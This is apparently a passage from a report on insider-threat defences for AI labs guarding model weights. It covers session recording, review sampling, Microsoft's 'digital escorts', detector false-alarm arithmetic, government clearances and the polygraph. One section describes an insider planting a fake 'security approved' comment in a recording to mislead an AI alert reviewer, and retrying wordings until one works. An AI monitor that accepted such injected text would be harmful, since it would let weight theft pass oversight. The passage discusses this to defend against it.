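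No gateway can detect a phone pointed at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs at ISL3 to block or limit screenshots, printing and copying to unapproved applications, but these controls don't prevent someone from photographing the screen. At ISL4 they add rooms where personal devices are banned, and searches on the way out. They cite a 2016 experiment in which testers stole information by sight, taking less than 15 minutes in about half of the attempts. After a leak, a session recording can narrow the search for the source by showing who had the leaked page open. Displaying the viewer's name faintly across sensitive pages would help more, since the name would appear in the photograph.

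### Recordings contain secrets too

A recording of someone working on the lab's most valuable training method reveals that method, so anyone who can play back all the sessions can learn about every compartment without joining any of them. Each recording should carry the labels of the material that appears in it, and only people cleared for that material should be able to watch it.

A session recording may contain passwords. Red Hat's recorder leaves out typed input by default because recording it would store every password in readable form. Secrets may still appear in the recorded output, such as when an engineer opens a configuration file that contains a key. SIMP's guide warns in capital letters that its audit logs will record sensitive details.

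On Red Hat's system, people need administrator rights to view recordings. At a lab, the people being recorded could therefore control the recordings. It would be safer to give playback rights to a small review team that can't alter the files, and to log each viewing. Downloads need particular care because Teleport decrypts a recording when someone downloads it, and the gateway's protections then no longer apply.

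Deleting recordings early leaves less for a thief to find in the archive, but it also destroys evidence. Google discovered Linwei Ding's first upload about 19 months after it happened, so a lab that kept its records for a year would have lost the earliest evidence in a case like his. One compromise is to keep the bulky screen recordings for a few months and the compact records of commands, files and connections for several years.

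### How many sessions to review

A recording that nobody watches is useful only after the lab has become suspicious for some other reason. Watching everything may be too expensive, so many organisations would have to pick a sample. If reviewers look at a random share s of sessions, and an insider misuses k of them, the chance that reviewers see at least one of the bad ones is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With 5 percent of sessions reviewed and ten bad ones, this comes to 40 percent. It assumes that a reviewer recognises misuse every time. If reviewers miss a share m of the bad sessions they watch, the formula becomes

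1 − (1 − s(1 − m))^k

and with m at one half, the chance falls to 22 percent. Real reviewers could do worse. The people in Anthropic's test of permission prompts caught about 14 percent of dangerous commands, and at that rate the chance of catching the insider would be about 7 percent. A trained reviewer with a ticket to compare should be more attentive, though.

| Share of sessions reviewed | Share of bad sessions that a reviewer recognises | Chance of catching 1 bad session | At least 1 of 3 | At least 1 of 10 |
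|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 7% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |

Random sampling works best against someone who misbehaves many times, but stealing weights may take only one session. Over a one-gigabit connection, copying the two-terabyte model would take three grants, so a reviewer who watched 5 percent of sessions and recognized every theft they saw would have a 14 percent chance of catching it. Over a ten-gigabit connection, copying would take one grant, and the chance would fall to 5 percent.

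Just-in-time access makes fuller review practical. The example lab's 60 weekly sessions contain only about 20 hours of privileged work, so one full-time reviewer could check them all, even if understanding a recording takes twice as long as watching it. Recording the ordinary work of all 400 researchers, at 40 hours each, would produce 16,000 hours a week, and reviewing just 5 percent of that at normal speed would take 20 full-time reviewers. The lab should probably review every session that touches weights, access rules or emergency accounts, and sample everything else at random so that nobody can count on escaping review.

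### Microsoft's digital escorts

The last row of the table describes someone who watches every session but understands very little of it. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had relied on supervision with this weakness for nearly a decade to protect US Defense Department computer systems.

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft maintained its cloud products with engineers around the world, including in China. To satisfy the rule, it used "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, often hired through staffing companies. An engineer in China filed a ticket, and an escort picked it up and met the engineer in a video call. The engineer then sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. The data was unclassified, but it included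 material that directly supports military operations.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Insight Global, one of the contractors, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour that mainly required a clearance and listed technical skills only as preferred. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. In his view, an escort couldn't prevent bad behaviour but did provide "a recording and a witness".

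Nobody has shown that an escorted engineer attacked the government's systems, and ProPublica acknowledged that this would be difficult to know. Microsoft said that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data, and that it reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said safeguards such as audit logs left minimal risk. Erickson also thought a malicious engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

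These extra layers matter, but the claim about direct access is weaker than it sounds, because an escort who pastes in whatever the engineer sends gives the engineer almost as much control as direct access would. The escort's clearance was evidence of loyalty to the government, but it gave no assurance that the escort could recognise a betrayal by someone else.

Microsoft announced in the same month that it would stop using engineers in China to support the department's cloud systems. It continued to defend the practice, describing the escorted sessions as "tightly monitored" in a statement to ProPublica that August. It also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. In its February 2025 security plan, Microsoft mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel", but not that those personnel included foreigners working abroad.

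The Pentagon rewrote its rules in September 2025. ProPublica reported that they allow only staff from "non-adversarial countries", which excludes China, and require escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise. Logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, and include the commands they ran and the settings they changed. NIST's guidance on maintenance had already called for technically qualified escorts. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that a December 2025 law put the ban on staff from adversarial countries into statute and named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

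Suppose an escort watches every session and recognises one bad session in 20. The escort then has a 40 percent chance of catching an insider who misuses ten sessions, the same chance as an expert who reviews 5 percent of sessions and misses nothing. The true figure for the escort is probably lower, because the formula treats each session as an independent chance, and an escort who can't read one script won't be able to read a similar one later.

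An AI lab could make the same mistake by giving its recordings to a security team that doesn't know how training systems work. The people who do know are mostly the engineer's colleagues, who may be inclined to trust her, and qualified reviewers from elsewhere would have to learn the secrets that appear in the sessions. For a compartment of 60 people, adding three reviewers would increase the number who know its contents by 5 percent. That increase seems acceptable, especially if the reviewers come from another team and the system assigns sessions to them at random.

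### When most alerts are false

Human reviewers will never see most of what 3,000 employees do, so the lab also needs software that picks out suspicious activity. This software can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Suppose three of 3,000 employees are malicious, and a detector catches 90 percent of malicious employees but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average, it will flag 2.7 malicious employees (0.9 × 3) and about 30 honest ones (0.01 × 2,997). Only about 8 percent of the alerts will be real (2.7 of about 33). The same arithmetic limits any screening test for something rare, including the polygraph.

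A detector that caught all three would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8 to 9 percent, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15 percent. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.09 percent of honest staff, or about one person in 1,100.

A lab should also check how often the detector evaluates staff. If it flags 1 percent of honest staff once a year, a small team can investigate the 30 cases. If it does so every week, it will produce about 1,560 false alerts a year, which would occupy three full-time investigators at four hours per alert. A vendor's claim of a 1 percent false-alarm rate is of little use unless the vendor also specifies the period and whether the rate is per person, per day or per action.

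Combining signs can make alerts much more reliable. NIST's controls call for comparing system logs with physical access records and nontechnical sources. Suppose a second detector is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Requiring both to flag someone leaves 2.4 true alerts and 0.3 false ones, so 89 percent are real. That independence is doubtful in practice, because an innocent researcher with a deadline may both work at night and download more files than usual. Requiring two signs also misses insiders who show only one.

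With 11 false alerts for every real one, an investigator should first check the records quietly. The ticket, the project plan or a calendar entry will often explain what happened. Calling in each flagged employee for an interview would put about 30 honest people under suspicion to reach two or three dishonest ones.

### Learning what is normal for each person

A fixed rule, such as an alert for anyone who downloads more than 500 files in a day, applies equally to a data engineer and a lawyer. Behaviour analytics estimates what is usual for each account and flags departures from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include behaviour analytics at ISL3, for service accounts and critical systems as well as people. They want alerts for sudden increases in the data someone opens, new routes into a compartment and unusual administrative actions.

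The simplest method compares today's figure with the person's own average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. An engineer who opens an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5, scores 8 on a day when she opens 60. Commercial tools combine many such measures and often compare people with colleagues in similar jobs.

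Even a strict threshold produces many alerts. If daily counts followed a bell curve, a score above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 days for each person. With 3,000 staff, that would be about four alerts a day from a single measure, and about 80 a day from 20 independent ones. Research activity also varies more than a bell curve predicts. Someone who joins a new project opens hundreds of unfamiliar files in the first week, just as a thief might.

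A patient insider can stay under the threshold. If the engineer takes two extra files a day, her score rises by only 0.4, but she still collects about 500 files in a working year. If she begins soon after she is hired, the software may learn the theft as part of her normal behaviour. Comparing her with colleagues might reveal the theft if their work is similar enough. The lab could also track long-term totals, such as how much of a compartment each person has ever opened.

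At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a much broader surveillance programme that combines door records, travel to risky places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of staff communications. The additional sources might catch an insider whose computer use looks ordinary, but they also turn up more innocent coincidences and intrude more on everybody else.

The same level includes "canary traps", slightly altered versions of sensitive documents that point to the person or group responsible if one leaks. A lab could also add decoy files that no one needs to open for their job. Decoy files don't require a model of normal behaviour, and their alerts are much more likely to be real, although a search tool that indexes every folder could trigger them all at once.

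Tests of behaviour analytics are hard to interpret because confirmed insiders are rare and companies seldom share staff logs. Researchers often use synthetic data instead. The best-known set, from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, simulates the logins, emails, web visits and file use of employees at an invented company, some of them insiders. Because the designers know who the insiders are, anyone can compare detectors on the same data.

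Synthetic data can't show how many false alarms a detector would produce at a real lab. Honest employees in a simulation do only what they are programmed to do, while real ones change projects, share machines and cover for sick colleagues. The designers also decide how common insiders are. If a test set had 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, the detector with 90 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms would flag 63 insiders and about nine honest people, so 87 percent of its alerts would be real, compared with 8 percent at the example lab. Planted insiders also don't notice that they are being watched or change their methods in response. A simulated office would also need notebooks, training jobs and AI agents to resemble an AI company.

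A lab could learn more about a detector by running it on the lab's own past logs and having a trusted employee act out a theft. Counting the alerts on ordinary days would give a realistic false-alarm rate, although alerts about a real insider nobody had caught would be counted as false alarms.

### AI systems that sort the alerts

Many companies can't afford to have people read every alert, and AI models can now do the first reading. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes that AI handles almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person gets involved. He says that OpenAI is increasingly connecting these alerts to limited automatic responses, while people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions.

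This is the company's own claim about security alerts in general, not insider cases. Brockman gives no figures for how many real problems the models dismiss or how many false alarms they pass on. In the same post he recommends OpenAI's security products to other companies, so he has a commercial reason to describe the approach favourably.

If a model dismissed 90 percent of the example lab's 30 false alerts but also 10 percent of its 2.7 real ones, human reviewers would receive about 2.4 real alerts and three false ones. The share of alerts that are real would rise from 8 to 45 percent, but the share of malicious staff whom the whole system catches would fall from 90 to 81 percent. The lab wouldn't notice that loss unless someone checked a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

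Brockman advises companies to introduce automatic alert sorting in steps. They can start by giving an AI agent read-only access to the logs and having it review alerts that people have already resolved. The agent summarises the evidence and recommends a decision, but a person makes every decision. Later, the agent can sort new alerts and eventually close narrowly defined types of false alarm by itself. Old alerts are a good starting point because the lab can compare the agent's answer with the earlier one. But if the first investigator wrongly cleared somebody, an agent that makes the same mistake will appear to be correct.

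AI can also summarise the recordings. Teleport offers this for terminal and database sessions, but not for remote desktops. Its software produces the summary after the session has ended and the recording has been uploaded, so it can't interrupt a theft. The summary also can't include anything the recorder missed, and if a script ran under a harmless name, the summary may well repeat that name. Teleport lets customers choose which company's model to use. A lab that chose an outside provider would be sending recordings of its most sensitive work to another company, so it should run the model on its own machines.

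An insider can also try to influence an AI reviewer through the file names, code comments and on-screen text in her recorded session, which she controls. She could add a comment stating that the security team has approved a transfer of weights as a test, and the model might accept this as true. Human reviewers can fall for the same lie, but an insider with access to the reviewing model could privately try hundreds of wordings until one worked. The reviewing system should therefore take approvals only from the access system's records, and should not close an alert about weights on the basis of a file comment alone.

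## How government security clearances work

Microsoft's digital escorts held US security clearances. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information. The United States has cleared several million people and publishes enough about the system for readers to follow a case from start to finish.

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Clearances have the same three levels, and a Top Secret clearance requires a deeper investigation than a Secret one.

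### From sponsor to decision

A person can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency, or a company working for one, sponsors them for a job that requires it. A sponsoring company must first have a clearance of its own. With few exceptions, the person must be a US citizen.

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that this step usually takes 3 to 10 days, plus another 2 to 5 days if the form needs correcting. According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the US Agency for International Development found errors in half of its applications.

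Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. It searches criminal, credit, employment and education records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours.

Many people start work before their investigation ends, after a preliminary decision based on the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. About 80 percent of workers going through federal vetting, including some who need no clearance, can do this, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though the council had this data from only about half of agencies. For cleared contractors alone, DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports about 91,200 interim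 decisions in fiscal 2025.

Letting people start work on an interim clearance, before the full investigation is finished, carries a risk. In *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, Jones describes 486 contractors whom the Defense Department denied clearances in 2017. It had already given 165 of them interim clearances, and 151 of those had problems that only the full investigation uncovered.

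#### The thirteen guidelines

An adjudicator decides the case from the investigators' file. Every agency uses the same 13 guidelines, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published as ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). They cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
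- personal conduct, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can reduce it. Suppose an applicant owes $40,000 in medical bills. Debt raises a concern because someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the problem is, whether the applicant could have avoided it and whether it is likely to continue. An illness she couldn't prevent and a repayment plan she has kept to would both help her. If she had left the debt off the form, she would also raise a concern under the personal conduct guideline, which is harder to resolve.

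The directive calls this weighing of favourable and unfavourable facts the whole-person concept. Doubt counts against the person being assessed, because "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". The adjudicator can also grant the clearance with a warning, or with conditions that control a known risk.

Disloyalty is rarely a major reason for refusing a clearance. Financial problems were a factor in 378 of the 486 contractor refusals that Jones describes, and allegiance is not among the listed reasons. The directive states that "there is no positive test for allegiance". Adjudicators mostly judge whether someone is reliable and hard to pressure, and they infer loyalty from the lack of evidence against it.

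#### Appeals

People who are denied a clearance can ask for a review. For contractors, the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out the procedure. The government explains its reasons in writing, and the applicant can respond and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. According to *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022), published by ClearanceJobs, a job site for cleared workers, the Defense Department's hearings office reviewed 462 appeals in 2021. It upheld 335 denials and found 127 people (27 percent) eligible.

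An applicant who is refused a clearance has little recourse outside the agency that refused it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside bodies should generally not review the substance of a refusal.

### Eligible does not mean admitted

A clearance makes a person eligible for classified information but does not entitle them to see any particular document. They also need to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and whoever holds the information has to decide that their work requires it, a condition officials call "need to know."

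Many more people are eligible for access to classified information than have it. According to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), 4.24 million people were eligible on 1 October 2019, but 1.29 million of them had no access. The gap has since widened in the Defense Department. By early fiscal 2026, about 5.5 million people there were eligible and 2.2 to 2.4 million had access, according to ClearanceJobs' reading of the official charts. Some of those without access have left their jobs but remain in the system until their eligibility lapses.

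### Checking people after they are cleared

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, so someone could run up debts or be arrested just after one check and go unexamined until the next. Continuous vetting replaces these periodic checks with automated searches of public and government records. When a search turns up something like an arrest, the system raises an alert, and officials decide whether to investigate.

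DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). By then, agencies had enrolled about 78 percent of the people they intend to cover with continuous vetting. The council still rated its progress on managing risk as "poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late.

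The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complain that there is no deadline for resolving alerts and that an unresolved alert can prevent an employee from moving to a new project. The employee may meanwhile remain in their current position of trust, so delays are bad for security as well as for the employee.

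Automated checks only find what someone has recorded, so another directive in the same series requires people with clearances to report certain things themselves, including foreign travel and some foreign contacts. If someone doesn't report a foreign contact, there may be no record of it.

### What the official figures show

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a clearance, whole government | 4.24 million, of whom 2.95 million had access | 1 October 2019 | ODNI |
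| Eligible for a clearance or a sensitive post | About 5.4 million | 1 October 2022 | GAO |
| Average time for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance | 243 days | Mid-2026 | ClearanceJobs, from a DCSA briefing |
| Average time for a contractor's first Secret clearance | 197 days | Mid-2026 | ClearanceJobs, from a DCSA briefing |
| Average investigation alone, high-risk and moderate-risk posts | 82 and 57 days | April–June 2026 | Performance Accountability Council |
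| Denials and revocations in the Defense Department's main caseload | 1,810 of 836,461 cases, or 0.22 percent | Fiscal 2021 | Jones, from DCSA figures |
| Denials at seven intelligence agencies | 0.0 to 8.5 percent | Fiscal 2015 | Jones, from an ODNI report |

Some of the rise from 4.24 million to 5.4 million is due to GAO counting people in sensitive posts who may never see classified information.

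Reported waiting times depend heavily on which cases are counted. Until 2026 the government reported the average for the fastest 90 percent of cases. In April–June 2026, high-risk investigations took 67 days by that method and 82 days when the council counted every case. GAO found that from 2020 to 2024 DCSA had dropped the slowest tenth of cases separately in each phase, which made the official averages too low. Investigation takes less than half of the 243-day wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, at 97 days, while adjudication takes 126.

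No agency publishes a current government-wide refusal rate. ODNI blacked out the relevant numbers in its 2019 report, the last it has released. The 0.22 percent in the table is a poor substitute because it mixes new applicants with people already cleared, and clearances with other kinds of vetting. It is also hard to reconcile with ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021), which reports an average of about 5,657 Defense Department denials and revocations a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019.

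Refusal rates at individual agencies are also hard to compare. The National Security Agency (NSA) turned down 9.2 percent of new applicants in fiscal 2014, according to C4ISRNET's *NSA, NGA lead in clearance rejection* (2015). The FBI reported 0.1 percent a year later, but it may drop unsuitable applicants before the clearance stage, and those don't count as denials. A low rate may also mean that an agency is lenient or that weak candidates don't apply.

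GAO's audit casts doubt on all of these numbers. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for April–June 2024 and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. The agencies were not a random sample, but they report on more than 90 percent of cleared people.

### The British levels

Britain has three main levels of national security vetting above a basic employment check. The basic check covers identity, right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work close to public figures or at sites that terrorists might target. A Security Check allows regular access to SECRET material and adds a review of the person's finances. Developed Vetting allows regular access to TOP SECRET material and adds a long interview about the person's private life and enquiries with people who know them.

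The Counter-Terrorist Check has no close US equivalent. It covers what someone could do at a site rather than what they could read, much like the example lab's separate rules for data-centre technicians.

### Special programmes and nuclear work

Some US secrets get more protection than a Top Secret clearance provides. A special access programme restricts a project to named people, much like a compartment at an AI lab, and may require extra checks. Only a few senior officials can create one, and they must first find that the threat is exceptional and that the normal rules aren't enough. The governing executive order also requires them to keep the number of programmes to a minimum, because each one makes it harder for cleared people to share what they know.

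The US Department of Energy applies the same 13 guidelines as other agencies when it decides who may have access to nuclear weapons or weapons-grade material. For the most sensitive jobs it adds the Human Reliability Program, because a completely loyal person could still cause a disaster while drunk or severely ill.

Workers in the programme must hold the department's highest clearance and renew their certification every year. Each renewal involves a supervisor's review, a medical examination, an interview with a psychologist and a new check of their security file. Workers take a written psychological test when they join and every three years afterwards, and random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year.

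Supervisors and colleagues must report behaviour that worries them, and a supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must take them off sensitive duties immediately. Under the rules, this is a temporary precaution rather than a finding against the worker, who keeps their clearance while doctors and managers investigate. That probably makes supervisors more willing to act on small doubts. But a worker who fears losing the job may hide depression or a drinking problem from the people meant to notice it.

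### Two cleared insiders

#### Edward Snowden

Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and worked as an NSA contractor in Hawaii. According to the House intelligence committee's 2016 review, he took about 1.5 million documents. He began downloading in bulk in July 2012 and left for Hong Kong in May 2013. Barton Gellman, a journalist who received the files, disputed several of the committee's claims about Snowden's career, but no one disputes that Snowden used his position as a systems administrator to gather material unrelated to his job.

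A US counterintelligence review, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2013, criticised his 2011 reinvestigation, which a private company had carried out. The investigators hadn't properly checked his account of an earlier security violation, and they had learned little from anyone who knew him besides his mother and girlfriend. A more thorough investigation might have raised doubts, but it is far from certain that he would have been refused clearance.

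The failures of access control are clearer. After the leak, the NSA announced that it would cut the number of administrators by 90 percent and require a second person to be present for some of their work. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully introduced the technology to monitor them. The NSA also lacked a reliable count from before the reforms, so it could not show how much the number had changed.

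#### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents, mostly about the war in Ukraine, in Discord chat groups until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that Teixeira alone was responsible for the leak, but that his unit had made it easier. His job, like that of the example lab's storage administrators, was to keep systems running, which didn't require reading what was on them. But the unit gave its technicians intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work, which blurred the need-to-know rule. A few people worked night shifts without supervision, and nobody controlled what they printed.

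A supervisor saw him making notes from classified material in September 2022, and the next month his superiors told him to stop looking into intelligence matters. In January 2023 someone again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. He kept his access throughout. The inspector general found that some colleagues did not report everything they knew, partly because they feared security officials would overreact, and that a full report could have ended the leak months earlier.

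The investigation before Teixeira's clearance had also found that he had been in trouble at school as a teenager over remarks about weapons and violence. No one told his unit, which the inspector general thought might otherwise have acted faster. His supervisors saw him taking notes without knowing about his past, and the adjudicator who knew about it wasn't there to see him do it.

Continuous vetting would not have closed that gap, because a supervisor's private memo about note-taking does not appear in criminal or credit records. In both cases, limiting what the technician could open and reviewing what he did open would have addressed the problem more directly than another background check.

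### Why known spies give no failure rate

A study for the Defense Department by Katherine Herbig (2017) identified 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. In 2019, 4.24 million people were eligible for access to classified information. Dividing the first figure by the second would not give the rate at which cleared people become spies, because the first covers seven decades and includes some people who had no clearance, while the second counts the people eligible on one day.

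Even a proper count would leave out uncaught spies, just as the list of company cases leaves out uncaught insiders. Suppose a government clears a million people and catches 20 spies among them over a decade. If it catches half of all spies, there were 40, or one in 25,000, but if it catches only a tenth, there were 200, or one in 5,000.

Detection can also take decades. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began passing secrets to Moscow in 1979, and the bureau did not arrest him until 2001. An assessment of the clearance system before his arrest would have counted him as a success.

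The benefit of vetting can't be measured from the number of spies alone, even if that number were known accurately. It also depends on how many rejected applicants would have become spies, which governments can't test without giving them secrets. Vetting may also deter some spies from applying, and they don't appear in any statistics. Many known spies began spying only after years of service, so their original investigations may have been correct at the time.

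### The polygraph

Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, also screen people with a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The Energy Department asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, whether the method worked. The council's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), contains a well-known calculation about screening for insider threats.

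The panel measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen honest person. This index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The panel then considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a test with an index of 0.90. An agency can adjust how readily such a test fails people.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Honest employees who fail | Spies who pass |
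|---|---|---|---|
| Fails people readily, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Fails few people, to spare the honest | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, 16 percent of the 9,990 honest employees fail the test (1,598 ÷ 9,990), and only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy (8 ÷ 1,606). With the second, one in 20 of those who fail is a spy (2 ÷ 41), but eight of the ten spies pass, so they keep their jobs and have a test result in their favour. No setting avoids both problems because spies are so rare, which is also why false alarms outnumbered true ones when the example lab searched 3,000 staff for three insiders.

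An accuracy index of 0.90 was generous, since the median was 0.86 in the laboratory studies the panel reviewed and 0.89 in the field studies. Nearly all of these studies tested people about a specific event, such as a staged theft. The panel thought accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower, because the examiner has to ask about vague possibilities. It also considered much of the research poor, and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for security screening.

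Later research has not overturned that conclusion. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, estimated that tests covering several issues were about 85 percent accurate, excluding inconclusive results. If that figure applied to both spies and honest employees, the test would catch eight or nine of the ten spies and fail about 1,500 honest people, much as in the panel's first setting. In 2019 William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, psychologists who have long criticised the method, reviewed the newer studies and found that their quality had improved little since 2003.

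Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow. Passing may have made his colleagues slower to suspect him, though two results don't establish an error rate for the test.

Agencies that still use the polygraph value it partly because people admit things during the interview, and because the prospect of a test may keep some spies from applying. The National Research Council considered both effects plausible but found little good evidence of their size. Both can occur even if the machine is inaccurate, as long as people believe it is accurate. Directive 4 reflects some of this caution by forbidding agencies to act against someone solely because an examiner reads the charts as deceptive.

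## Company controls compared with government clearances

A government clearance covers a person and can last for years, while just-in-time access covers one task and lasts a couple of hours. A lab could use either or both to control who has access to its weights. The table compares the company controls described so far with a US clearance for a contractor's employee.

| Point | Company controls | Government clearance |
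|---|---|---|
| Subject of the decision | Work history at hiring; after that, each request for privileged access | Past conduct, finances, foreign ties and health, under 13 guidelines |
| Who decides | A compartment owner or an approver, usually a colleague | A government adjudicator who doesn't work with the person |
| Evidence | References, bought background reports, the employee's own declarations, tickets and logs | A long questionnaire, government and credit records, interviews with people who know the applicant |
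| How long it lasts | Hours for a grant; until the next review for a compartment | Until the government withdraws it or it lapses, with automated checks in between |
| Speed | Minutes for a grant; days or weeks for hiring checks | 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, though an interim one can come sooner |
| Cost | Software, and staff time every week | The government pays for the investigation; the employer bears the wait |
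| Foreign nationals | Can get access, unless export rules require a licence | Not eligible, with few exceptions |
| Appeal | Usually a request to a manager | Written reasons, a reply and a hearing, but little review by outside bodies |
| Change of employer | The new employer starts again | Another agency or contractor can usually accept it |
| Penalties for a breach | Loss of access, dismissal, a lawsuit, or prosecution for theft of trade secrets | Loss of the clearance and of any job that needs it, or prosecution for mishandling classified information |

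At the example lab, approving 60 requests and reviewing the recordings takes about 45 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. Clearances would take less staff time but leave jobs unfilled. If 12 of the 120 administrators leave each year and every replacement waits 243 days for a clearance, about eight posts at any given time will be empty or filled by people who can't yet do the work.

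Clearances work better than company checks when people change jobs. AI staff often move between rival companies, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. A lab that quietly dismisses someone for copying files may tell the next employer only the dates of employment. Government investigators keep a file and question former colleagues, so the next agency has a better chance of learning about the misconduct. An unfair entry in that file also follows the person from job to job.

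Penalties for leaking government secrets and stealing company secrets are hard to compare from individual cases. Jack Teixeira got 15 years for leaking classified documents, while Linwei Ding got just under 12 months for stealing documents from Google. The difference isn't only due to the law, because Teixeira had posted military secrets during a war. But a lab can't count on a sentence as long as his to deter its staff.

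### What each system can catch

Government vetting can reveal things that a company has no good way to see. Investigators can look up an applicant's debts and arrests, interview neighbours, and check what the government already knows about the applicant's foreign contacts. An employer often has only the applicant's word on these matters. Its checks may miss someone under pressure from a foreign creditor, who may have excellent references and a valid ticket for every access request.

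But vetting can't detect later events, such as Ding's contacts with Chinese start-ups. Mint also cites the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A check before he was hired couldn't have found those payments, but repeated financial checks might have, if the money went through accounts they covered. Limiting which users' data he could open, and logging what he did open, would have addressed the problem whatever his motive.

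In the same article, Aviv Nahum criticises the usual practice of verifying people's identity and then trusting whatever they do. His company, Above Security, sells software that detects insider risks, so he has an interest in saying this, but the description fits the cases of both Edward Snowden and Teixeira.

The invented theft rates from earlier sections allow a rough comparison. The lab had an 11 percent chance each year of at least one theft through its 120 administrators' accounts. Hijackers and the accounts' owners each contributed half of the theft rate. Suppose government vetting would keep out half of the dishonest owners.

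| Controls in place | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11% |
| Government vetting only | 9% |
| Just-in-time access only | 6% |
| Both | 3% |
| Both, with approvers who read nine requests in ten | 1% |

Vetting alone does little in this example because it doesn't stop thefts through hijacked accounts. It becomes more valuable once just-in-time access prevents most of those thefts, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from dishonest account owners. The ranking of the two controls depends on the invented even split between thefts through hijacked accounts and thefts by owners. If dishonest owners caused nine thefts in ten, vetting alone would lower the yearly chance of theft to about 6 percent, while just-in-time access alone would lower it only to about 10 percent.

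### Governments limit access too, and companies vet people

The government also has need-to-know rules and lists of named people for special programmes. After Snowden's leak, the NSA promised a two-person rule for some administrators' work. Pistillo and colleagues point out that federal standards from 2012 call for monitoring user activity on all classified government networks. Companies check references and criminal records.

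Governments can ask more intrusive questions, see more records and threaten heavier punishment than companies can. But a company can change its access rules in an afternoon and has a better idea of which files an engineer needs.

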